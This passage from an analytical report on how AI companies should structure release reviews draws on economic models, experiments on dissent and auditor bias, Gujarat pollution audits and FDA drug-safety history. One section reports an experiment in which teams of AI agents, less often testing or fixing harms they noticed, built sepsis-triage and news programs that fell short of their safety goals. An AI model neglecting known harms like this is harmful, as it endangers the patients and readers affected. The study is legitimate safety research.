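A veto can still matter when the reviewer is uninformed. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one possible project would harm the superior, who can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not the harmful one. A safety case similarly requires the builders to show that a model is safe enough, instead of requiring reviewers to show that it is dangerous. This tactic requires evidence that the reviewer can check. If the builders can offer only their impressions, the reviewer must either trust them or refuse, and the choice will depend heavily on which mistake the reviewer gets blamed for.

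### One-sided blame

Suppose a false release does nine times as much harm as a false hold. The company should then hold a model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%, since at that point the expected harm from the two errors is equal. A reviewer who takes the blame for false releases and none for false holds will hold back any model with any chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer takes a tenth of the proper blame for false holds, the threshold rises only to about 1%. The reviewer will then hold back models with a 1% to 10% chance of being dangerous, even though releasing them would do more good than harm on average.

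Reviewers tend to be blamed more for approving an unsafe system than for holding back a safe one, because the first mistake is much easier to see. This gives them a reason to be too cautious. Deployment advocates have the opposite incentive, since they get credit for launches and can often share the blame for later harm with everyone who signed off.

The effect of one-sided blame depends on the stakes. If a possible catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a delay, the right threshold for a veto is already close to zero, so a reviewer who ignores the harm from delay will make few extra mistakes. For ordinary harms, such as mediocre medical advice to people who would otherwise get none, one-sided blame could do real damage.

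In Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme, one-sidedness is useful because it keeps each advocate searching for evidence. Beniers and colleagues assign separate losses to keeping the default when a change was justified, changing when it wasn't, and changing in the wrong direction. The decision-maker bears those losses, and the advocates can ignore them. The scheme works only as long as the advocates don't make the decision. A reviewer who is blamed only for false releases and also holds a veto is an advocate acting as judge. That reviewer also has little reason to search, because refusing is safe for the reviewer regardless of the evidence. This is a reason to let someone else overturn a hold, or to require reviewers to support it with evidence after a set time. Either rule weakens the reviewer's power, so a company that adopts one should be able to explain who would stop the chief executive from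 abusing it.

### Dissent and independent risk managers

Disagreement can improve a decision even without advocates or vetoes. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a firm in which an informed decision-maker chooses a project and someone else, who may know less, carries it out. Each has a favorite project. If their favorites differ, the decision-maker has more reason to follow objective evidence, and the choice is more credible to the person who must do the work. The drawback is that people put less effort into projects they dislike.

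This economic model describes safety staff inside a product team better than it describes a separate review body. Engineers who must build an AI model's safeguards have some influence even without a veto, because they will put less effort into a launch they think is reckless. The economic model therefore gives some support to embedded review, provided that the embedded staff have different preferences from their managers. If a manager hires only people who are enthusiastic about launching, they will put in the effort but won't act as a check.

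Another 2009 paper, *Financial Risk Management* by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, examines when an independent reviewer fails. A trader proposes one of two assets with the same average return, and a risk manager approves or refuses. A public signal indicates which asset is more likely to pay off. The trader is biased toward the riskier asset, because bigger gains bring bigger bonuses and losses cost the trader nothing. The risk manager doesn't pay for losses either, but approving a purchase uses up capital that could support other investments, so a purchase that looks unlikely to pay off is harder to justify. Expecting this, the trader more often proposes the asset that the signal favors. The risk manager thus improves the decision by changing what the trader proposes. Similarly, AI builders who expect a review might fix a model before submitting it.

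The condition for this to work can be calculated if the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time. With no risk manager, the trader follows the signal as long as the bonus on the riskier asset is less than 2.3 times the bonus on the safer one. A risk manager with flat pay raises that limit to 5.4. If the risk manager instead earns twice as much when the riskier asset succeeds, the limit is 2.7. With flat pay but a signal that is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25. Independence therefore adds less when the trader's bonus is steep, when the reviewer shares in the gains, or when the evidence is weak. Landier and colleagues show that riskier assets have a similar effect, even if the risk manager's pay is flat.

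As a remedy, the paper also proposes charging more capital for an asset that goes against the signal. In the model, a large enough surcharge always restores good proposals. In practice, the remedy depends on decent information and accurate prices, and the paper quotes UBS's admission that it had passed cheap funding to its business units without adjusting for how they used it. The equivalent at an AI company might be longer testing or more expensive safeguards for any model with a worrying result.

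A trader with much to gain can defeat the review by offering the risk manager a better job on the trading side in return for approval. This is more likely to work when the gap between their potential rewards is larger. The examples from banks are anecdotes, but researchers can test some of these predictions with data on bank risk officers.

AI companies seem to meet several of the conditions for failure. Reviewers who hold shares in the company gain from a successful launch, even if their manager has nothing to do with the product. They may also hope to move into research or product jobs. The signal from testing can also be poor, as when Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many of its tests. A separate reporting line wouldn't fix any of these problems. Paying safety reviewers in cash, or in shares they can't sell for many years, might help with the first, although the shares would still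 rise with the company's success.

### Who can be the judge

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument depends on a judge who weighs both sides' evidence fairly. Tirole calls this a "strong assumption" and sets aside the question of whether it holds in order to study the search for information. That question is hard to ignore at an AI company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has or shares the final say. A chief executive is responsible for revenue, fundraising and competing with other companies, and is usually a deployment advocate too, however much they care about safety.

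A biased judge makes worse decisions and also weakens advocates' incentive to search for evidence. If the chief executive in the first example acts on unopposed proof of danger only half the time, the safety advocate's chance of winning falls from 0.21 to about 0.1, and the reward needed to keep them searching doubles to 9.5c. If the chief executive never acts on such proof, no reward tied to the decision is large enough. Reviewers might still write careful reports out of conviction, but the company would give them no incentive to do so.

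The economic model also requires proof that the judge can check. An AI evaluation can supply it for some dangers, because a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute. It is much harder to prove that an AI system won't deceive its users, or that a dangerous ability is absent rather than hidden. The economic model treats a search that finds no danger as no evidence at all. In practice, such a search is often the main argument for release, and its weight depends on how hard someone looked, which the judge can't see.

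The judge could be a board of directors instead of the chief executive. The rules that partly shield OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards from commercial pressure should help them stay neutral. But a judge also needs real authority, and Aghion and Tirole use boards as an example of formal authority without real authority, because executives often dominate them.

Executives can also choose what the directors hear. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2006) study how the sponsor of a proposal can win over a group by giving selected information to key members, whose support then persuades the others. A chief executive could do this without lying by briefing two respected directors before a meeting. A board is therefore a credible judge only if the safety reviewers can brief it directly, preferably before it hears the case for launch.

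A regulator has less stake in the company's profits and could be a better judge in that respect. But Tirole warns that officials who know more than the politicians above them can slant information to favor an industry, and an AI regulator would depend on developers for much of its information. It would also face one-sided blame, perhaps more than a company reviewer does, because it gains nothing from a successful launch. The question is mostly hypothetical for now because the new AI laws leave the release decision to the company, so the neutral judge that the theory requires would have to come from inside it.

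## Experiments on dissent, assigned sides and independent auditors

Economic models predict how advocates and reviewers will behave if they follow their incentives. Experimenters can test parts of that prediction by assigning similar people to different roles or employers and comparing their behavior. Assigning the roles prevents the people with the most doubts from choosing to be the critics. The experiments below involve students, managers, forensic psychologists, accountants, factories and teams of AI agents. None involves a company deciding whether to release an AI model, so the results apply only to the extent that each experiment's setting resembles that decision.

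### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

The easiest way to get opposition to a launch is to assign someone to argue against it. In a 1986 experiment with business students, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for small groups to choose a strategy. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, the other half must also build a rival plan from opposing assumptions. In the consensus approach, everyone discusses the problem until they agree. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

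Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attributed the gain to better use of members' existing abilities. Groups that used either form of conflict made better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, but consensus groups did not. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy also beat relying on an expert's plan without organized criticism. In a later paper on groups that met in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk, citing more than 20 years of research, credited both techniques with an improvement.

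It is less clear which technique is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than the other two methods, and participants also liked it best. If that holds for AI companies, safety reviewers should not only list objections to a launch but also propose their own plan, such as a release to a few partners, and defend it against the launch team's plan.

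But these groups had an easier job than a release committee. Everyone worked from the same case materials, nobody's bonus depended on the outcome, and the groups had no reason to hide anything from their critics.

People also respond differently to a sincere critic than to one playing a role. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants decided how much compensation to award. Each participant learned that two others also favored a low sum. In some conditions, another person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The experimenters scripted identical arguments for both versions. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view instead of considering the problem more broadly.

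In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real view was unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the devil's advocates. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

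The strategy experiments found that devil's advocacy improved group decisions, so Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding from research like Nemeth's that it "doesn't work." An appointed critic can expose a weak plan without making anyone else more open-minded. The strategy experiments measured the quality of the final plan, whereas Nemeth measured how people thought after hearing a dissenter.

The devil's advocate who believed the assigned position is the closest match to a safety reviewer. Most safety reviewers presumably worry about the risks they raise, but everyone knows that raising them is their job, so colleagues may discount a sincere warning as part of the role. An objection from an engineer on the product team might be more persuasive because objecting isn't part of the engineer's job, which favors embedded review. Neither line of research tests whether assigned critics find more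 evidence, which is the main benefit that the theory of advocates predicts.

### How an employer affects judgment

Assigning people a side can also change how they read the evidence. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. According to Big Think, each expert scored four real past cases, using a checklist for psychopathy and a tool for predicting whether sex offenders will reoffend.

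Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defense. Murrie and colleagues measured effects of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate an offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defense expert would about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. In a real trial, lawyers can choose experts who already lean their way. In this study, the researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the gap shows that working for a side is enough to shift some experts' judgment.

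*Adversarial allegiance* (2015) notes that only some experts were swayed by their assigned side and that psychologists disagree about the cause. Possible causes include group loyalty, a habit of looking for confirming evidence, and money. The experts also judged their own risk poorly. After the study, the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard for *Bias in the Court* that participants typically named people in the opposite kind of job from their own. The quality of the evidence may also matter. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes research in which defense experts may have judged flawed evidence more harshly than prosecution experts did.

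If AI reviewers behave similarly, a launch team and a separate safety team will often disagree about the same test results, especially noisy ones. The experiment measured the gap between the two groups but not the accuracy of either, so it can't show which side would be right. A safety team with a strong identity could become biased toward seeing danger, just as a launch team becomes biased toward seeing safety. Separation would then give the decision-maker two biased readings instead of one, which helps only if they know to correct for both.

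In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can put such loyalties aside. They gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five cases that accounting standards did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a gap of a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

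The real effect may be larger. These auditors were probably on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias." The experiment also changed only a line about who had hired them, and they had no real client to please.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people from universities and newspaper advertisements and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. After advising their clients on the price of a company, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. The agents earned extra money if this valuation came close to a neutral panel's estimate, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

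How the agents were paid made no detectable difference to these private valuations. Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a chance of future business, and all three groups showed the bias. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's.

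A third experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their clients were off by $1.4 million in the client's favor, and those who did were off by $3.5 million, but the difference could be due to chance. Of all the agents, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were right.

These results suggest that paying safety reviewers in cash instead of shares won't make them impartial if they still work for the head of the product. They also count against letting a chief executive who has spent months promoting a model to investors act as the neutral judge of its safety. However, the second experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The payments were also tiny, and a reviewer with a fortune in company shares has a much stronger motive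 than someone earning $9 in an afternoon.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independent review can change what happens in practice comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The rules looked strict because the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

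But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a reformed system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditors found. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

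Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some ordinary plants, which still used the old system. Auditors there falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the backchecks showed that 59% were. Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

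The reform cut the share of readings falsely reported as compliant by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at ordinary ones, so the change did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at ordinary ones. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few very high readings at ordinary plants account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1%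 of readings shrank the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think the high readings were real.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package because they considered the sample too small to test each part separately. The overall result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from checking, but some comparisons within the data help answer that question.

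| Arrangement | Who chose and paid the auditor | Backchecks | Bonus for accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | The plant | Only near the end | No | About 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Ordinary plants whose auditor had recently had a backcheck | The plant | Yes | No | More accurate reports, on tentative evidence |
| Reformed plants, first year | Lottery and central fund | Yes | No | Auditors reported more pollution from the start |
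| Reformed plants, second year | Lottery and central fund | Yes | Yes | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations as bonuses began |
| Independence without checking | Lottery and central fund | No | No | Not tested |

Checking probably has some effect without independence, because auditors became more accurate after a backcheck even when the plant was still paying them. Rewarding accuracy seems to add to the combined effect of independence and checking. The evidence for both findings is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers did not randomly vary checking or rewards on their own. The experiment does not show that independence works without checking, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have had much effect. An unchecked auditor could keep the extra money and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. Checks would also be weaker without independence,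 because plants would keep hiring auditors known to be lenient.

Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang that is closer to the situation of an AI company because it compares two teams inside one organization, a credit rating agency. Both teams judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This was not an experiment, and the surveillance team may have had other advantages, but the result is what separation should produce.

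AI developers today usually choose their own outside evaluators, which was also the main flaw of the old audit system in Gujarat. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with evaluators assigned by lot and a second team repeating a random sample of the tests. This would work best for tests with clear results, such as whether a model can break into a given computer system.

Lotteries also have a drawback that mattered less in Gujarat, where an auditor could measure a plant's emissions in a day. An evaluator may need months to understand a developer's models and methods. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Evaluators would also need someone to act on their findings. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish them, and a developer that can ignore its reviewers has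 no comparable reason to change.

### Safety roles in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that used AI agents instead of people. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's models. AI agents are cheap enough that the researchers could run each arrangement about 30 times per model, which would be hard with human organizations.

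In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, since catching that many cases would cost about $1,445 per patient even without any false alarms. In the other task, agents built a news recommendation program that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract many views, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

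In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The teams usually did worse on safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap of all, at 3 points.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the teams safer. The table shows each method's average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models. The score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

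| Arrangement | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Designated safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Safety review did not reliably close the gap on either task. Reviewers had to approve each coder's work and were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Results were much the same whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the project manager. Shared responsibility, where the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem they saw, also failed on the sepsis task. Requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager did no better.

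The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's work. Before assigning tasks, the project manager wrote the safety document, which stated the system's safety requirements. Using both was the most reliable arrangement, but on the news task it only partly closed the gap for one model, Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the teams did worse because no agent felt responsible for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so the figures do not prove that the behaviors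 caused the gap.

The safety lead resembles an embedded reviewer with unusual power. A third task, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, came closer to separation. It used an independent ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. With the older model Opus 4.1, this made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's. The tasks were too different to show which kind of lead is better, but the results suggest that reviewers need authority over the whole product, whichever team they belong to.

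A higher safety score does not always mean a better decision. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at a cost of $4,000 per patient. The safety document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, and in release decisions that caution could hold back more releases that are safe. The researchers used a single agent's balance between the goals as the target, but nobody knows whether that balance is right.

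These agents are poor stand-ins for human staff in other ways. They had no salaries, careers or shares, and they all worked toward the same goals, so the experiments could not test whether advocates would hide evidence from a safety lead or force one out. Agents may also keep to their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow instructions closely, whereas a human may ignore a problem out of fear of a manager. The findings apply more directly to companies that use teams of AI agents for safety work. Such a company should test the whole team, because single-agent results did not predict how a team of the same agents behaved.

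## Drug safety offices and the officials who approve drugs

Unlike most participants in experiments, officials who regulate medicines have careers to protect and earlier decisions to defend. Some regulators also separate the people who approve a drug from the people who study the harm it causes after approval, and outsiders have examined the results several times.

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. It is necessary because the clinical trials before approval usually enroll too few people, for too short a time, to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear. They also tend to leave out patients who have other illnesses or take other drugs. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned approval and later monitoring to different offices, but left the power to act on new harms with the office that had approved the drug.

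### A large office that decides and a small one that advises

*Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how two FDA offices handled drug safety. The Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve a drug and, if problems appeared later, whether to seek a new label, limits on distribution, or withdrawal. The Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm and sent the Office of New Drugs written analyses, which often included recommendations. It belonged to a different branch of the FDA's drug center, so the two offices had no common superior below the center's director.

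In fiscal year 2005, the approving office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. Fees from drug companies covered more than half of the approving office's spending. The fees came with goals for how quickly that office should make decisions, but the safety office did not work to those goals.

The FDA did more safety work than these figures suggest. The agency estimated that the approving office spent 51% of its time on safety, the equivalent of about 365 people, or more than three times the safety office's entire staff. Most of the FDA's safety work was therefore closer to embedded review. The separate office added a second opinion from people with different training. The approving office's physicians relied mainly on clinical trials, while the safety office's pharmacists and epidemiologists used reports of side effects and records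 from ordinary medical care.

The safety office rarely chose its own questions. Its main monitoring division completed about 600 analyses in fiscal year 2004, and the approving office had requested 71% of them. The division had initiated only 7% itself, and that share had been falling.

### Vioxx

Two FDA officials gave the Senate conflicting accounts of the painkiller Vioxx on the same day. Graham (2004) spoke as a senior scientist in the safety office (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Kweder (2004), deputy director of the office that had approved the drug, spoke for the agency (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*).

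The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Kweder said the data covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no added risk of heart attack or stroke. Graham told the senators that an early study by Merck, the manufacturer, had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack.

A stronger signal came in November 2000 with the publication of VIGOR, a Merck trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. Patients taking a high dose of Vioxx were five times as likely to have a heart attack as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients in pain, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right. It had also excluded people who took low-dose aspirin to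 protect their hearts.

The safety office was also unsure about Vioxx. In 2001, its staff analyzed reports of heart problems among people taking the drug and concluded that the data could not show that it was the cause. GAO explains that many of the users were older people, who have a relatively high rate of heart problems anyway. An independent reporting line did not improve this evidence.

The FDA and Merck took from February 2001 to April 2002 to agree on a new label, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Kweder testified in March 2005 that the delay occurred because the law did not let the FDA dictate a label (Senate HELP Committee, *FDA's Drug Approval Process*, 2005). Each side rejected many of the other's proposals. The final label described the heart risk and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but it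 did not put the risk in the "Warnings" section. Graham testified that the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. An independent safety office would have faced the same legal limit, so the 14-month delay is weak evidence against the FDA's internal structure.

The events of 2004 are better evidence. Graham had been working with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization, on a study of 1.39 million patients' records. The patients included 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its rival Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, the high dose of Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7, and the low dose by 1.5.

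In August, Graham asked for clearance to present these results at a conference and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. By Graham's account, managers threatened to block the presentation unless the conclusion changed. The director of the approving office suggested changing it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Kweder described the exchange as scientific comment and said Graham then revised the conclusions voluntarily. The two accounts are partly compatible, since comments from managers who can refuse clearance are hard to treat as mere advice.

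According to Graham, a senior manager in the safety office itself called the study "a scientific rumor" on September 22. Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later. The company had compared the drug with a placebo in people at risk of colon polyps, and after 18 months the patients on Vioxx had begun to show a higher risk of heart problems and stroke.

Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US. He reached that range by applying the risks found in two Merck trials to the number of people who took the drug. The Kaiser study gave an estimate of nearly 28,000.

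Graham blamed a conflict of interest in the approving office, which would have to admit that a drug it had called safe was dangerous. He also criticized the safety office's own managers, who in his view saw their job as pleasing the approving office. If that is right, a separate reporting line did not make those managers independent, perhaps because the approving office had the power and most of the money.

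Graham also objected to the standard of proof. The approving office wanted strong statistical evidence that a drug worked before approving it, which protects patients from useless drugs. According to Graham, it then wanted equally strong evidence of harm before acting against a drug, which favors keeping the drug on the market. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.5%, a one-year trial with 4,000 people in each group would be expected to record 60 heart attacks on the drug and 40 without it. Such a trial would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 7,700 people in each group. Among a million users, the same drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

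Kweder replied for the FDA that the agency had insisted on careful monitoring of heart risks in Merck's long-term trials, and that this had led to the withdrawal. Kweder also described a five-step plan, which included a study by the Institute of Medicine, a search for a permanent head of the safety office, and a panel to hear scientific disputes within 30 days. None of the steps gave the safety office any power over drugs. But Kweder told the senators that an independent safety office deserved consideration, according to the Pink Sheet's *“Independent” Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*.

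FDA managers made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit Graham, according to a *Washington Post* report that California Healthline summarized in *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

### What two reviews found in 2006

GAO found that the safety office's problems went well beyond Vioxx. The office had had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. Some of its staff said their analyses fell into a "black hole" because the approving office answered late or not at all. The approving office's director conceded that its staff probably did not always explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The safety office's managers couldn't have spotted the pattern because they did not track their staff's recommendations. When GAO asked for a summary of the safety actions recommended in 2004, they could not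 supply one.

The approving office also set the agenda for most meetings of the FDA's outside advisers and twice kept safety staff from presenting their findings. The table shows those two disputes and two others.

| Drug | What safety staff wanted | What the approving office did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arava, for arthritis | Withdrawal because of liver failure (2002) | Disputed the cases and kept the staff from presenting them | Still on sale when Graham testified in 2004 |
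| Antidepressants for children | Interim advice against all but one (2004) | Kept the analyst from presenting and had outside experts recheck the cases | The FDA required warnings about suicidal thoughts later that year |
| Bextra, a painkiller | The strongest type of label warning, for skin reactions (March 2004) | Asked for another analysis, then agreed about five months later | The FDA asked for its withdrawal in 2005 |
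| Propulsid, for heartburn | Some staff in both offices wanted to propose withdrawal | Sought further label changes | Left the market |

In three of the four cases, the FDA or the manufacturer eventually took stronger action. This is only modest support for the safety staff's judgment, because GAO chose its cases from drugs with significant safety problems on which the FDA had acted, and GAO did not assess the science. The approving office excluded the Arava analysis because it believed that some of the patients did not have acute liver failure or that the drug had not caused it, but it could have let the advisers hear both sides. The heads of the drug center and the approving office later told GAO that restricting the antidepressant analyst had been a mistake.

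GAO's recommendations were modest and did not include giving the safety office authority of its own. GAO wanted the FDA to track safety issues, clarify the safety office's role in advisory meetings, and improve a dispute process that nobody had yet used and that staff might not consider independent. It also suggested that Congress consider giving the FDA more power to require studies of drugs already on sale.

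The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, went further. Its committee got the impression that safety staff were "marginal players." Leaders of the drug center told the committee that the safety office lacked trained staff and analytical skill, and that its conflict with the approving office was a squabble that didn't need management's attention. The criticism of the staff may have been partly fair, but an office with little money and constant changes of leadership will struggle to get skilled people, and the lack of skill can then seem to justify the office's low status.

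The committee also reported signs of pressure inside the approving office. In a government survey of 401 drug reviewers, most of whom worked there, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure worked or whether the reservations were sound. But it suggests that moving safety staff into the approving office would have exposed them to the same pressure.

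The committee proposed keeping the two offices' staff separate but giving the offices joint authority over any safety action once a drug was on sale. A member of the safety office would also join the team reviewing each new drug, comment formally on the safety findings, and write the recommendations for monitoring after approval. The committee hoped that this arrangement would improve the safety staff's judgment as well. Colleagues had called them too risk-averse, as one would expect of people who studied only harms and took none of the blame for keeping a useful drug from patients.

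The committee did not recommend a fully separate safety center, but according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*, it warned that one might become necessary if its other proposals fell short.

### After the 2007 law

The FDA planned to give the safety office a clear role in approvals and to put a senior safety manager in each drug review office, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. In May 2007, GAO's *Drug Safety* testimony to Congress still called for further action.

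Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act that September. The law let the FDA require studies of drugs already on sale, order safety changes to labels, and make companies follow plans for managing serious risks. It also authorized more money for drug safety. A company now has 30 days to respond to a proposed label change. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days, after which the agency can issue an order. On this timetable, the Vioxx label change would have taken a few months instead of 14. The law gave the FDA more power over drug companies, but it did not settle which of the agency's offices would use that power.

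The two offices dealt with that in a 2009 agreement that promised the safety office an equal voice on significant safety issues. Congressional auditors reported later that year that the FDA intended to transfer more authority to the safety office but needed a proper plan. In 2015, nearly ten years after the complaint about tracking, the FDA had a tracking system, but the auditors found that its data on safety issues and required studies were too unreliable for systematic oversight.

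The diabetes drug Avandia tested the new relationship. In 2010, some safety staff, including Graham, wanted the drug withdrawn because of the risk of heart attacks, while many reviewers in the approving office wanted to keep it on the market. The FDA's leaders heard both sides in public and chose tight restrictions. European regulators suspended the drug. In 2013, after outside experts rechecked the main trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. The safety staff got a much better hearing than they had on Vioxx, but this time their alarm was probably overstated, and withdrawing the drug might have been a false hold.

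The director of the drug center still settles disputes between the offices, so that person's independence and experience matter a great deal. At least five people held the post in 2025, some of them temporarily, and a director who may leave within months is in a weak position to overrule either office.

### Europe's separate committee

In 2012 the European Union set up a separate committee for drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). It has members from every EU country, as well as independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. PRAC can recommend that regulators restrict a drug, suspend it or change its label. The recommendation goes to the committee that assesses new drugs for approval if the drug was approved across the whole EU, or to a group of national regulators if it was approved country by country.

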